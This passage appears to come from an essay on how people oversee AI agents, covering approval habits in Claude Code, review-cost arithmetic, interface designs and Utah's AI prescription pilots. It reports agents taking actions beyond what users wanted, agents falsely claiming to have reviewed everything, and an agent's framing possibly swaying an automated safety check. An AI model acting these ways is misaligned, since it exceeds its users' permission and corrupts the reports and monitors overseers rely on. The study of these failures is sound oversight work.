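Expertise might affect how people respond to an agent's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less. In the judgement-calls trial, by contrast, IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced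 the agent's influence. Both findings are plausible, because expertise helps people recognise a wrong method, but there is no error to recognise when both methods are right. With samples of 20 and 50, however, the difference between the findings may not mean much.

### Eloquence, effort and belief in the agent's skill

In both main experiments, people agreed with an agent that wrote well, but neither experiment shows that the writing caused the agreement. Participants in He et al.'s study may have accepted the plan because it was plausible, because they expected software to work, or because they did not want to trace every step of a currency exchange for a few pence. The analysts may have found the agent's argument convincing, but accepting it also let them get on with their work, and they had some reason to think the agent was competent at statistics.

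Many analysts in the trial might have accepted the agent's choice even if it had given no argument and only ticked one of two boxes before they looked. KIberblick compares the result to *anchoring*, in which the first figure mentioned pulls later estimates towards it. The listing prices swayed the estate agents even though nobody argued that the prices were accurate.

A further trial could separate these explanations using the same four decisions. Some analysts would see only a ticked box, some would also read a plain argument for that option, and some would read the same argument in polished prose. The agent would run the analysis both ways beforehand, so that either choice took one click and neither saved effort. To vary how skilled the analysts believed the agent to be, the researchers would show some of them a record of good past work and others a record of poor work. The decisions would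 not need right answers, because the researchers can use the coin flip to measure influence without them.

The best hint so far about why people follow the agent comes from the analysts who had already taken a side. Most of them gave up their view when the agent disagreed, even though it was not saving them the trouble of forming one. That makes saved effort a less likely explanation for this group, although giving in is also easier than arguing. The result does not show whether the agent's argument or its reputation swayed them. According to IT之家, analysts who trusted AI less were not reliably harder to sway, which counts a little against reputation. But almost everyone followed the agent, so a sample of 50 people is too small to show what distinguishes those who didn't.

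## How much autonomy operators grant

The analysts in the farming trial deferred to their agent one decision at a time, whereas Nadia approved every future purchase at once when she clicked "always allow". Whether she granted too much autonomy depends on how much effort checking would take and how much harm an unchecked mistake would do.

### When it pays to skip a review

Suppose Nadia has an agent write a program for her. Reviewing it would take an hour of her time, worth $100, and a fault she doesn't find would cost her $500. Call the cost of a review c, the loss from an undetected failure L, and the agent's reliability r. If a review catches every failure and fixing one costs nothing extra, she pays c when she reviews and (1 − r) × L on average when she doesn't. She should therefore skip the review only if

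r > 1 − c ÷ L

With her figures the threshold is 1 − 100 ÷ 500, or 80%.

In the earlier example, an operator who read an agent's assured report as she would a human expert's thought it 86% likely to be right, when the true figure was 71%. If Nadia makes that mistake, she expects an unreviewed program to cost her about $70, so she skips the $100 review. But 285 of the 971 assured reports in that example were wrong, so skipping the review actually costs her about $147 on average.

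Mistakenly believing 86% instead of 71% changes Nadia's decision only when a fault would cost between roughly $340 and $720. If it would cost $5,000, the threshold is 98%, and she reviews the program on either figure. If it would cost $200, the threshold is 50%, and she is right to skip the review on either figure. Polished reports could therefore often mislead operators about reliability while changing few of the permissions they grant.

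Real reviews miss things. If a review catches only a share q of failures, the rule becomes

r > 1 − c ÷ (q × L)

If Nadia's review catches half of all failures, her threshold falls to 60%, so she is right to skip the review with an agent that is reliable only 71% of the time. She might do better still by reviewing more carefully, if that doesn't take much longer.

Reviewing agents' work also takes longer as they do more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively did six hours of work for every hour their human colleagues worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees in that position will leave much of it unread, whatever they think of the agents.

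### What users of a coding agent allow

The most detailed field data come from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked by default for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

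Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as users shifting from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

Interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance, though it is reasonable to interpret them that way. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user had enough help to continue alone.

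The rise in automatic approval also has several possible causes. New users start with manual approval switched on, so part of the rise may come from people discovering the automatic setting. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been permissive from the start.

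A good record could also explain some of the autonomy operators grant. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic used its own model to judge which tasks had succeeded, but if those judgements are roughly right, these users gave the agent more autonomy as its performance improved.

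Survey evidence offers some support for the link between trust and autonomy. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about tasks they might hand to an agent, from booking travel to managing money. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more of the task, as did those who had already used AI for that task and those who expected to save money. These are stated preferences about imagined agents, and they cannot show whether trust came before or after the wish to delegate.

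Operators may also grant autonomy without meaning to. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. It compares their experience when the agent wrote files or sent emails without warning to the confusion of pilots whose automation does something unexpected. Such an operator has allowed an action she never considered, so it is hard to attribute her permission to trust.

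### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe, so these rates don't prove that nobody reads the prompts.

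The users and their commands changed between March and August, so the two figures don't show that people grew more careless. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off, so the 97% covers only the requests that still reached a person.

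To find out whether people notice danger, someone has to plant it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use the agent in a specially built test environment. They knew they were under evaluation but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give this breakdown:

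| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, while 110 would have passed both.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Fifty harmless commands are some evidence that the next will be harmless, which might justify reading less closely but not approving a plainly dangerous command after reading it. Most testers had presumably stopped reading, as people do when they monitor a consistent machine while doing other work.

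Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we don't know how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of safe commands, as users do in practice, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, which is modest, and their response bias (c) would be about −1.5, which is a very strong tendency to approve commands of either kind.

If Nadia's reviews caught 13.6% of failures, each would save her only about $20 of the $147 she stands to lose. A review that took even 15 minutes would cost her more than it saved.

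### A company's test of its own product

Anthropic had an interest in the test's result. It published the test in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most of its subscription plans, and its newer models are more useful when they can work for long sessions without interruption. In the same announcement, it advertised that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes).

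The design of the test probably favoured the automated check, because the testers were working on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer has more reason to look twice at a command that would delete her own database. Still, developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

A second comparison, based on real sessions, is less convincing. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are unusual. The difference may come from who uses each mode and which sessions get flagged.

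Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The article calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

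Other researchers have found similar inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most actions that exceeded the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

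Knowing about the dangers did not make these developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might be both better informed and quicker to approve. The answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible.

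### Does the prose explain the approvals?

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of its individual permission requests. If articulate language made people approve things, users should reject the plans less often, because plans contain much more of it than permission requests, which may consist of a single command.

This counts against fluency as the main reason people click "allow". Habit explains it much better, because a developer may see a few plans in a day but hundreds of prompts. The falling catch rate in longer sessions also suggests habit, since there is no reason to think the agent's prose became more polished after the fiftieth prompt.

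The comparison does not rule out the possibility that fluency misleads developers. A developer may reject a plan without finding an error in it, because she wants a smaller change or has had a better idea. Plans also go wrong more often than single commands, if only because they contain more decisions. The 39% figure might have been 50% if the same plans had been clumsily written.

Requests to approve a plan differ from requests to run a command in content as well as style. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the typical request to run a command shows one raw line. People may reject plans more often than commands because a plan gives them something to disagree with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a Python program called setup.py,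 which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage it examined, uninformative prompts like this were part of the problem, and in 80 the user had switched to automatic approval.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Seeing a concrete change may make developers more cautious. The developers who inspected diffs may also just be careful people, although careful code reviewers in general were no stricter about actions.

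An agent's prose could also influence approvals without appearing in the approval prompt. Suppose Nadia reads a confident plan, approves it, and then accepts the forty terse command prompts that follow because the commands seem to be part of the plan. A comparison of approval rates for prompts and plans would not detect this influence.

To keep the agent's prose from influencing its automated check, Anthropic shows the check only the user's messages and the agent's actions. An earlier version that also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools caught fewer of the actions that went too far. Anthropic suggests that the agent's framing may have influenced the check's decisions, though the longer text may just have been harder to follow. This result comes from an automated check, and people may respond differently to an agent's account.

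Fluent prose also doesn't easily explain why some operators grant more autonomy than others. Nearly four fifths of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed used Claude Code, so most of them read much the same kind of writing, yet they granted very different amounts of autonomy. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, explained 2.1%. Fluent prose might raise everyone's trust equally, but something else would then have to explain the differences between developers.

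Under the review rule, the 2.1% is worrying, because both the agent's reliability and the harm a failure does depend on the kind of work. However, most of the variation is unexplained, and some of it may come from developers each adjusting autonomy to the task in their own way. Wu and colleagues also point out that many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project, which makes it inconvenient to vary autonomy by task.

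The agent's developer also strongly influences how much autonomy users grant. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. When a developer changes the default to one that interrupts less often, users who leave their settings alone grant the agent more autonomy, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

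### The case that operators grant too little

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, provides some evidence for Anthropic's "deployment overhang". It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, meanwhile, the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

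As Anthropic acknowledges, the figures are not directly comparable. Five hours is how long a task would take a person, and 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, so a fast agent might finish a five-hour job in 42 minutes. A 50% success rate also gives an operator little reason to stop checking. Under the review rule, she should skip a review only if it costs more than half as much as a failure would.

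The kinds of action agents take provide a better argument for more autonomy. Of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. If an operator can easily undo a mistake, L is small, and stopping to approve the action may do more harm than good. However, a model classified each action from its context, and Anthropic warns that the model tends to overestimate human involvement. Reversible actions can also still be expensive to undo.

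Workers' preferences seem consistent with this. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers wanted more human control over nearly half of the tasks than experts considered technically necessary. But technical necessity is only one reason to keep control. In the survey by Wheeler's group, people who feared that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation. Someone who declines an agent's help with speeches because she enjoys writing them is not underusing the agent.

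The same operator can grant too much autonomy for some actions and too little for others, so evidence of one does not contradict evidence of the other. A developer who approves a hundred harmless commands one by one has granted too little autonomy for them. If she then approves a command that deletes a database just as automatically, she has in practice granted far too much for that one. An average over all her decisions would hide both mistakes.

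Developers review some actions somewhat more carefully than others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. But developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

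When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, reliability came up in 66% of the answers. More than half included a request for limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them. These requests make sense under the review rule, since a clearer view makes checking easier and an undo button reduces the loss from a failure. With these changes, an operator could reasonably grant an agent more autonomy even if it had not become more reliable.

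### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's tone and measured how much autonomy operators then granted it. *Mind the Style* (2026) varied a chatbot's communication style but measured users' satisfaction and task success. Herdağdelen and colleagues varied which option the agent argued for and measured what people chose. Waytz and colleagues gave a car a voice but did not compare how long each group left the self-driving features on.

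A company that runs a coding agent could fairly easily randomly assign users to receive polished or curt reports, then record which actions they let the agent take without approval over the following weeks. The users would need to be new to the agent, because long-time users could already judge it by its record, and permissions they had granted earlier would stay in force however the new reports were written.

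An experiment on whether polished reports lead users to grant an agent more permissions should include tasks where failure would be neither trivial nor disastrous. Users might grant permissions when failure is trivial and refuse them when it is disastrous, however reliable they think the agent is. The experiment should also ask users to estimate the agent's reliability, because polished reports could badly distort those estimates without changing the permissions users grant.

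## Interfaces that show performance apart from tone

If polished reports mislead operators about an agent's reliability, an interface could give them better evidence. Nadia's screen might show how often the agent has booked overnight flights correctly, or copy the arrival time from the airline's confirmation, and keep the agent's own account of its work one click away. Researchers have proposed or tried several such designs, mostly with simple AI advisers rather than agents. The results depend a good deal on what people can do when they doubt the AI.

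### A number beside the answer

One design shows the probability that each answer is correct. That probability must come from a system whose estimates have been checked against real outcomes. An agent's own "I'm 90% sure" at the end of a report doesn't meet this requirement, because it only states the agent's confidence as a number.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave 72 people eight facts about a stranger, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked whether the stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions. After each one, they saw information from an AI model and submitted either their own answer or the model's. A right answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two.

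Half of the participants learned how often the model was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10. The researchers had confirmed that these figures matched the model's results. Half of those who saw the figures, and half of those who didn't, had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its answer first, much as an operator does when she lets an agent act without approval.

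People who saw the figures used the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see the figures used it about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same for people who handed cases over without seeing the model's answer, so the display made both kinds of reliance follow the model's reliability from case to case.

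However, the final answers were no more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model did better at every level of confidence, so participants would have got the most answers right by always using its answer. When they rejected an answer the model was 55% sure of, they fell back on their own guesses, which were even less accurate. When the model was very sure, they seldom disagreed with it anyway.

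Zhang and colleagues expect the display to help more when people know things the model does not. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the model for some participants and telling those participants they had done so, but the model was only about one percentage point less accurate without it. In a second experiment, they replaced the confidence figure with coloured bars showing how each fact had influenced the prediction. People who saw the bars did not rely on the model more when it was more confident, but there were only nine of them.

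An operator can usually check an agent's work instead of guessing whether it is right. Suppose again that a review costs Nadia $100 and an undetected fault costs her $500, so she should skip the review only if the program is more than 80% likely to work. If she knows only that the agent succeeds 60% of the time, she reviews everything, at $100 a program. Now suppose a display correctly shows that half of the programs have a 95% chance of working and the other half have a 25% chance. She can review only the second half. Faults in the first half then cost her an average of $25 a program, and her average cost across all programs falls to $62.50.

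That saving disappears if the figures don't separate good work from bad, as was the case with the coding agents that Kaddour's group tested.

### Committing or waiting first

Another approach holds back the machine's answer until the person has started to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call this a *cognitive forcing function*. Their participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

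The researchers tried three ways of making people think first. In one, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made a decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, or had no AI. Each of the 199 people in the analysis used two designs, assigned at random.

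| Identifying the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first reduced overreliance by a quarter. The three designs did not differ significantly, so making people wait may work as well as making them commit to an answer. But on the meals that the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

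Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people did better on the meals the AI got wrong but worse on the rest. If people were right about 56% of all meals and 8% of the quarter that the AI got wrong, they must have been right about roughly 72% of the rest. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. People therefore gained 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost about five on the other three quarters.

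On these rough figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time, the value of r at which 19 × (1 − r) equals 5 × r. With a more reliable AI, the delay would be justified only if it prevented unusually harmful mistakes. The five-point loss may be partly due to chance, since it comes from subtracting averages that the paper does not compare directly.

People also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were less keen to use them often (3.62, compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the drop was larger and statistically significant, from 3.75 to 3.44. Yet these people benefited most, following 57% of the wrong suggestions when they had to think first, compared with 77% when the suggestion appeared at once.

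When the AI was wrong, participants overall did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by asking customers which they prefer could easily discard the one that helps them catch more errors.

Nadia won't want to search for flights herself before she sees the agent's choice, but she could enter her latest acceptable arrival time before the report appears. The interface could then show that time next to the arrival time on the ticket. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would require identifying doubtful outputs, which depends on the same confidence estimates that agents currently make badly.

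### Traces that are easier to check

In principle, an agent's trace already separates what the agent did from how it sums up the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, of whether people can use traces to find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. All the participants worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents, so they were probably better at finding errors than most operators.

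In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

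Participants complained that the trace, which listed each action with summaries and screenshots, was long and repetitive. The researchers therefore tried three shorter displays for finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a *specification*. The specification listed the requirements a right answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that nobody in the family would bring a guest.

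| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by six judgements. Each display had its own set of tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer with the specification, which might explain some of its advantage.

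Participants' explanations for accepting wrong answers are more revealing than the scores. Several said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote, adding that they might have done the same. A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can follow one and still misread a price. Other participants cited the mere presence of supporting evidence, though some had not viewed all of it.

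For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The effect sizes below are *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

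| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, compared with 35 with the standard trace. One can work out from the published averages that the two extra correct judgements were both of right answers that people had rejected when they used the standard trace. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors.

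The other results are little more certain, because the samples are so small. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not have helped people find errors faster. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. That comparison is between 11 missed errors and 11 others, and some must have come from the same people, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden real differences between the interfaces.

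Still, the rise in misplaced confidence deserves a larger test, because the new interface's green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand, putting one beside each requirement that was recorded as met in the agent's own trace, even when the trace was wrong. "It just seems like it's 100% confident," one participant said of the ticks.

A tick can look like the result of an inspection when it only repeats the agent's claim. Removing the agent's sentences from the screen is therefore not enough to separate performance from tone. The tick has to be based on something other than the agent's account. For Nadia, the interface could compare the arrival time in the airline's confirmation with the meeting time in her calendar. Anthropic's automated check of commands similarly ignores the agent's messages.

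### Track records by type of task

A track record shows an operator how an agent has performed before, but a single overall figure can mislead her. Suppose Nadia's agent has booked 61 of 69 flights correctly, or 88%. If it got 58 of 60 daytime flights right but only three of nine overnight ones, the 88% is too low for her daytime trips and far too high for an overnight flight like the one to Lisbon. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about accuracy scores for a whole model. Earlier studies had found that showing these scores raises trust, but the scores may not help people see which cases deserve it.

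Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing operators a record for each type of task before they delegate. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons in which people saw two models' replies to the same prompt and picked the better one. A program sorts the prompts into 30 types by meaning. For each type, it calculates two figures:

win rate = comparisons the model won ÷ comparisons it took part in

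tie rate = comparisons that ended in a tie ÷ all comparisons

When a user makes a request, the system shows the predicted task type, which the user can correct. It then assigns the task to the model with the highest win rate for that type and displays the reasons. If the tie rate is above a set threshold, the system treats the task as risky and takes a precaution, such as asking a question or having a second model audit the work.

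Gu has not tested the display on users. The paper reports two statistical analyses, in which the type of task helped predict which model would win a comparison and how difficult a prompt would seem. These results support the idea that models have different strengths, but they do not show that people who see the figures delegate more wisely. Gu also warns that high scores could themselves cause overreliance.

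Win rates are also an awkward choice of data for an interface meant to correct for good writing. They record which reply people preferred, and people may prefer the better-written one, so the score could itself reflect fluency. Win rates are relative too, so a model can win most of its comparisons on tasks that every model does badly. Ties are similarly ambiguous, because two replies may tie when both are excellent or when both are poor.

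A record for agents should count tasks that someone or something has checked, rather than rely on the agents' own reports. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, more than half of the claims to have reviewed everything were false, and a record built from those claims would have made the work look much better than it was.

Splitting the record by task type also leaves fewer tasks in each group. Three successes in nine overnight bookings are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 70%. An operator therefore needs some idea of how uncertain an estimate from a short record is.

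### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose an agent has done n tasks without an error. If its true error rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of such a run is

P(no errors in n tasks) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5% and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

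When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, if an agent completes n tasks without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean tasks and about 0.6% after 500. An agent with an error rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The true rate may well be much lower than the bound. A single error in n tasks raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n.

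The rule combines neatly with the rule for reviews, under which an operator skips a review when the error rate is below c ÷ L, the cost of the review divided by the loss from an undetected failure. To be confident of that from a clean record alone, she needs 3 ÷ n to be no larger than c ÷ L, or

n ≥ 3 × L ÷ c

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on error rate | Largest loss at which she can skip a $100 review |
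|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about $3,300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about $16,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 |

For the $500 program, 15 clean tasks are enough. Quicker checks remain worth doing for a surprisingly long time. Opening a ticket takes Nadia a minute, worth about $1.67 at $100 an hour. If a wrong ticket costs her $600, she would need nearly 1,100 clean bookings before the record alone justified not looking. Someone who already has good reason to think the agent reliable could stop sooner.

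An interface could apply the formula automatically. It would at first ask for approval every time, count the checked tasks of each type, and offer to stop asking once the record was long enough given the loss at stake. I know of no published test of such an interface with operators of general-purpose agents, but regulators in Utah have approved something similar for medicine.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

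In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data. It offers only topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne.

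The system's autonomy increases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which goes up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a sample of the prescriptions.

Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, says that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions and that the final sample is 10% a month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician and weekly sampling.

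To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets. These include agreement with physicians in 95% of cases and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The rule of three applies to the second target. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is about 3%. If there are still none after 500, it is about 0.6%. The true rate is probably far lower for a treatment as mild as most acne creams, but the pilot's record could not establish that. Among 10,000 later patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious events.

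The agreement target is looser. A system could pass the first stage with five disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so the system may well do better. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, since two dermatologists might choose different creams.

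In the third stage, sampling would detect a decline slowly. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a month and a fault makes 5% of them unsuitable. A 10% sample contains 20 prescriptions and has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one unsuitable one. Even then, the physician would see one odd case and could not easily tell it from an isolated mistake. Reviewing every case with a side effect helps, but only with faults that patients notice.

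An earlier Utah pilot by Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions, keeps a separate record for each type of drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a plan in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. If they found no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%. Keeping separate records is sounder than pooling all drugs, because a good record with one class may be weak evidence of how the system performs with another.

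A rule for widening autonomy leaves open who should apply it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the program to stop because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The head of the board said he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news. A panel of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program.

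### When the record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that future tasks resemble past ones and that someone noticed every error. A new version of the model breaks the first assumption. The record covers only the old version, and the new one may be better on average but fail where the old one did not. An operator could restart the count, or rerun the old tasks on the new version and check whether any results change. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health requires written approval from all parties for any amendment to the company's proposal and safety protocol. That requirement would cover a new model only if the protocol specifies the model in use.

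The same assumption fails more gradually as tasks get harder. Operators tend to give a trusted agent more ambitious work, so the tasks in its record are usually somewhat easier than the ones it does next. One hundred correct bookings of daytime flights are very weak evidence that an agent can book overnight flights, and a clean record of prescribing creams for mild acne would not justify letting a system prescribe pills for severe acne. The tasks in a record may also be less independent than they seem. If Nadia's agent books the same Monday flight to Chicago 50 times, those bookings give her about as much evidence as a single one would.

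Rare but severe failures are also difficult because no practical record is long enough. To show that an agent deletes a database less than once in 10,000 tasks, an operator would need about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. Limiting the damage is easier. If the agent can't delete live data, or can spend at most $300 without approval, L is smaller and a shorter record is enough.

The assumption about reviewers may be the least safe. If reviewers notice only a share q of errors, a clean record limits the rate of errors they notice, which is q × p. The bound on the true error rate is then

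p ≈ 3 ÷ (q × n)

If a reviewer catches only half of all errors, the upper bound on the error rate doubles, to 6% after 100 tasks with no reported errors. The testers who supervised Anthropic's coding agent refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, 100 tasks with no reported errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 22%, and 500 such tasks with a rate of about 4.4%.

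Physicians choosing acne treatments are presumably much more careful than testers clicking through prompts. But they may see the system's recommendation before forming their own view, and wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Physicians would then catch fewer errors and agree with the system more often, making the safety target easier to meet without the system being any safer. Their agreement would be better evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the system's, as in one of the forcing designs.

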